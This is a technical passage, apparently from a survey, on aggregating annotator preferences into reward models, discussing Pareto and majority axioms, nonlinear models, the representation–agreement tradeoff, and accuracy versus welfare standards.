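The criticism of loss-based rules doesn't depend on having complete rankings in practice, and it is stronger because the rules fail even with full information. The guarantees for the new rule, however, require knowing every unanimous preference and which response the majority prefers in every pair, which single comparisons rarely reveal. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these by sampling, or by fitting weights to each annotator and inferring the rest of the ranking. Sampling works reasonably well for majorities,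 but it cannot establish unanimity, since someone who wasn't asked may disagree.

The guarantees also assume that each annotator's ranking is feasible. Nasipuri and colleagues observe that without this assumption, there may be no feasible ranking that respects all the unanimous preferences, in which case the rule returns nothing.

### Richer models and better-chosen comparisons

Pareto optimality can also fail when the reward model is nonlinear. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights. Two features and three annotators are enough for it to fail. Their results cover the Bradley–Terry loss, and they conjecture that the results extend to transformers of fixed size.

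In these theorems, the model comes first, and the dataset is then built to be too complicated for it. The example for polynomials of degree $k$ has $k(k+1)+2$ responses, which is 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. A large reward model may be flexible enough to respect every unanimous preference in its training data, but that wouldn't determine how it scores E.

Hollender and Kraiczy therefore restate the Pareto condition for all possible responses. Whenever every annotator's weights favour a move in some direction through the feature space, the reward must rise in that direction, even if the data contain no such comparison. Provided such a direction exists, this is equivalent to requiring that

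$$\theta=\sum_i w_i\theta_i,\qquad w_i\geq 0,$$

with at least one positive $w_i$, where $\theta_i$ are annotator $i$'s weights. The model's reward must be a weighted sum of the annotators' own rewards. The fitted weights in the example, (0.32, 0.22), are not such a sum, because they would require a negative weight on the third annotator.

They prove that loss-based training of a linear reward satisfies the restated condition if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly, every comparison has the same length in feature space, and at least two annotators differ. The loss must also be convex, never decreasing, bounded below and rising at zero. Bradley–Terry training can violate the condition when the directions are uniform but the lengths are unequal.

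Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference in features before computing the loss. In the example, this gives $\theta\approx(-0.40,\,2.03)$ and the order B, A, D, C, with E above them all. D now beats C, as everyone wants, but the model puts B above A although a 2–1 majority prefers A. The example's directions are far from uniform, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majority consistency fails even in their ideal setting, where the directions are uniform. Dong and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy with two guarantees, but the November 2026 version of Hollender and Kraiczy's paper establishes only the Pareto one.

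Giving up the majority condition may be no great loss. If 51% of annotators share one set of weights and 49% share another, the condition requires the model to use only the first set, and to switch entirely to the second if 2% of annotators change sides. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is desirable, and a compromise does seem better when one function has to score every response.

Nasipuri and colleagues instead measure how far a linear reward falls short. They add an adjustment to each response's score and find the smallest total adjustment that satisfies both conditions, dropping some majority preferences if these form a cycle. Since a new response has no adjustment, they also design a version that penalises errors made by the linear part alone. They tested it on 500 questions, each with four statements ranked by five people, using 768 features per statement.

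| Preferences the linear reward reversed | Bradley–Terry | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The improvement is large, but the percentages measure errors on the same preferences the method was fitted to. They show that a linear reward could satisfy nearly all of these preferences and that Bradley–Terry fitting didn't find it. They don't measure performance on unseen statements, where the method might do worse because it fits 768 weights so closely to 2,000 statements.

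### When the features decide what counts as a different response

Two responses with identical features must get identical scores. The features therefore determine what the alternatives are, which an election settles before anyone votes. Dong and colleagues study this choice in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They compare a reward model's expected loss with the loss of a predictor that knows the exact share of people who prefer each response in each pair, and split the difference into two parts:

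- The embedding loss is the cost of treating different responses as the same.
- The agreement cost is the cost of fitting single numbers to the preferences that remain visible, which may contain cycles.

Their example has three responses, with two-thirds of people preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that sees only the first feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third. A model that sees both can distinguish all three, but no set of rewards fits the cycle. If pairs are drawn at random, with repeats allowed, the best fits have these losses:

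| Features used | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total | Dong and colleagues' lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Both | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.012 |

The lower bound comes from their main theorem, which says that the total is at least

$$2e+\frac12\left(\log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}\right)^2\bar P.$$

Here $e$ is the mean squared error from averaging over responses that the features cannot distinguish, and $\bar P$ is a weighted frequency of cycles in which every majority is at least $\tfrac12+\delta$, with $\delta=1/6$ in the table. The theorem assumes that each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with personal utilities, and that the reward model's predictions are no more extreme than the preferences visible through its features. If each larger set of features preserves every distinction made by the smaller ones, adding features never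 increases $e$ and never decreases a lower bound on $\bar P$.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the richest feature set can be worse than an intermediate one. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot answers, adding features lowered the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

The decomposition doesn't by itself explain that pattern. Adding features cannot raise a model's best possible total loss, because the model can leave them unused. In the example, the second feature only moves the loss from one column to the other. If the total rises, the cause must be imperfect training, limited data or the restriction on how extreme the predictions may be. Coarse features only hide a disagreement between annotators, by treating the disputed responses as one.

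### Restated axioms, accuracy or welfare

One response is to write axioms for functions over features. Dai and Fleisig argue that these axioms must apply to scores, not winners, and must specify whether they cover unseen responses and people. Their version of unanimity requires that if everyone in the population values $a$ above $b$ by more than some margin, the model's scores must also differ by more than that margin. They drop other conditions, such as the requirement that a rule never produce ties, because these make little sense when nobody is choosing a single winner.

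Their version of Condorcet consistency differs greatly from the original because it depends on total benefit rather than majorities. It requires the model to prefer $a$ to $b$ when people's average valuation of $a$ is sufficiently higher. A reward function that averages everyone's weights automatically satisfies both this condition and unanimity, but the developer has to know how strongly each person feels, which rankings don't reveal.

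Developers can instead judge a reward model by how well it predicts people's choices, which they can test on new data. Dai and Fleisig describe this as the usual standard in machine learning. An and Du add that axiomatic guarantees cover the worst case regardless of how common it is, so they can exclude methods that work well on realistic data. The constructions above are open to this criticism because they rely on carefully placed near-copies.

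However, choosing accuracy as the standard means choosing a voting rule. The ranking that predicts the most comparisons correctly is the one that disagrees least with the ballots, which is the ranking Kemeny's rule selects. With a linear reward, maximising accuracy is the linear Kemeny rule, which can contradict a unanimous preference. A developer who scores models by Bradley–Terry loss instead is using a different voting rule. Either standard works well when annotators mostly agree and their errors are noise, but predicting annotators' choices doesn't resolve their disagreements about values.

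A third standard is welfare, the total benefit people get from the responses. If everyone prefers one response to another, it also has higher total welfare, so this standard respects unanimity. Its weakness is again that ballots don't show strength of preference. In the four-response example, adding up the annotators' weights gives (1, 6), which puts A above B. If the third annotator's weights were (−4, 0) instead of (−1, 0), no ballot would change, but the sum would be (−2, 6), which puts B above A.

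Voting theorists handle this uncertainty by measuring distortion, which is the most welfare a rule can lose under any utilities that fit the ballots. Dai and Fleisig doubt that the measure transfers directly, because it relies on a finite list of alternatives and ballots that cover most of it. They suggest looking for rewards that do well under a range of assumptions about how annotators' choices relate to their interests, for example that annotators are biased towards long answers.

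Halpern and colleagues caution that the trained chatbot may not meet the standard a developer adopts for the reward model, whatever that standard is. Suppose everyone prefers A to B and the reward model correctly scores A 1 point higher, but the starting model was ten times as likely to write B as A. With a penalty of $\beta=1$ for moving away from the starting model, training multiplies the odds of A over B by about 2.7, so the chatbot still writes B about 3.7 times as often as A.
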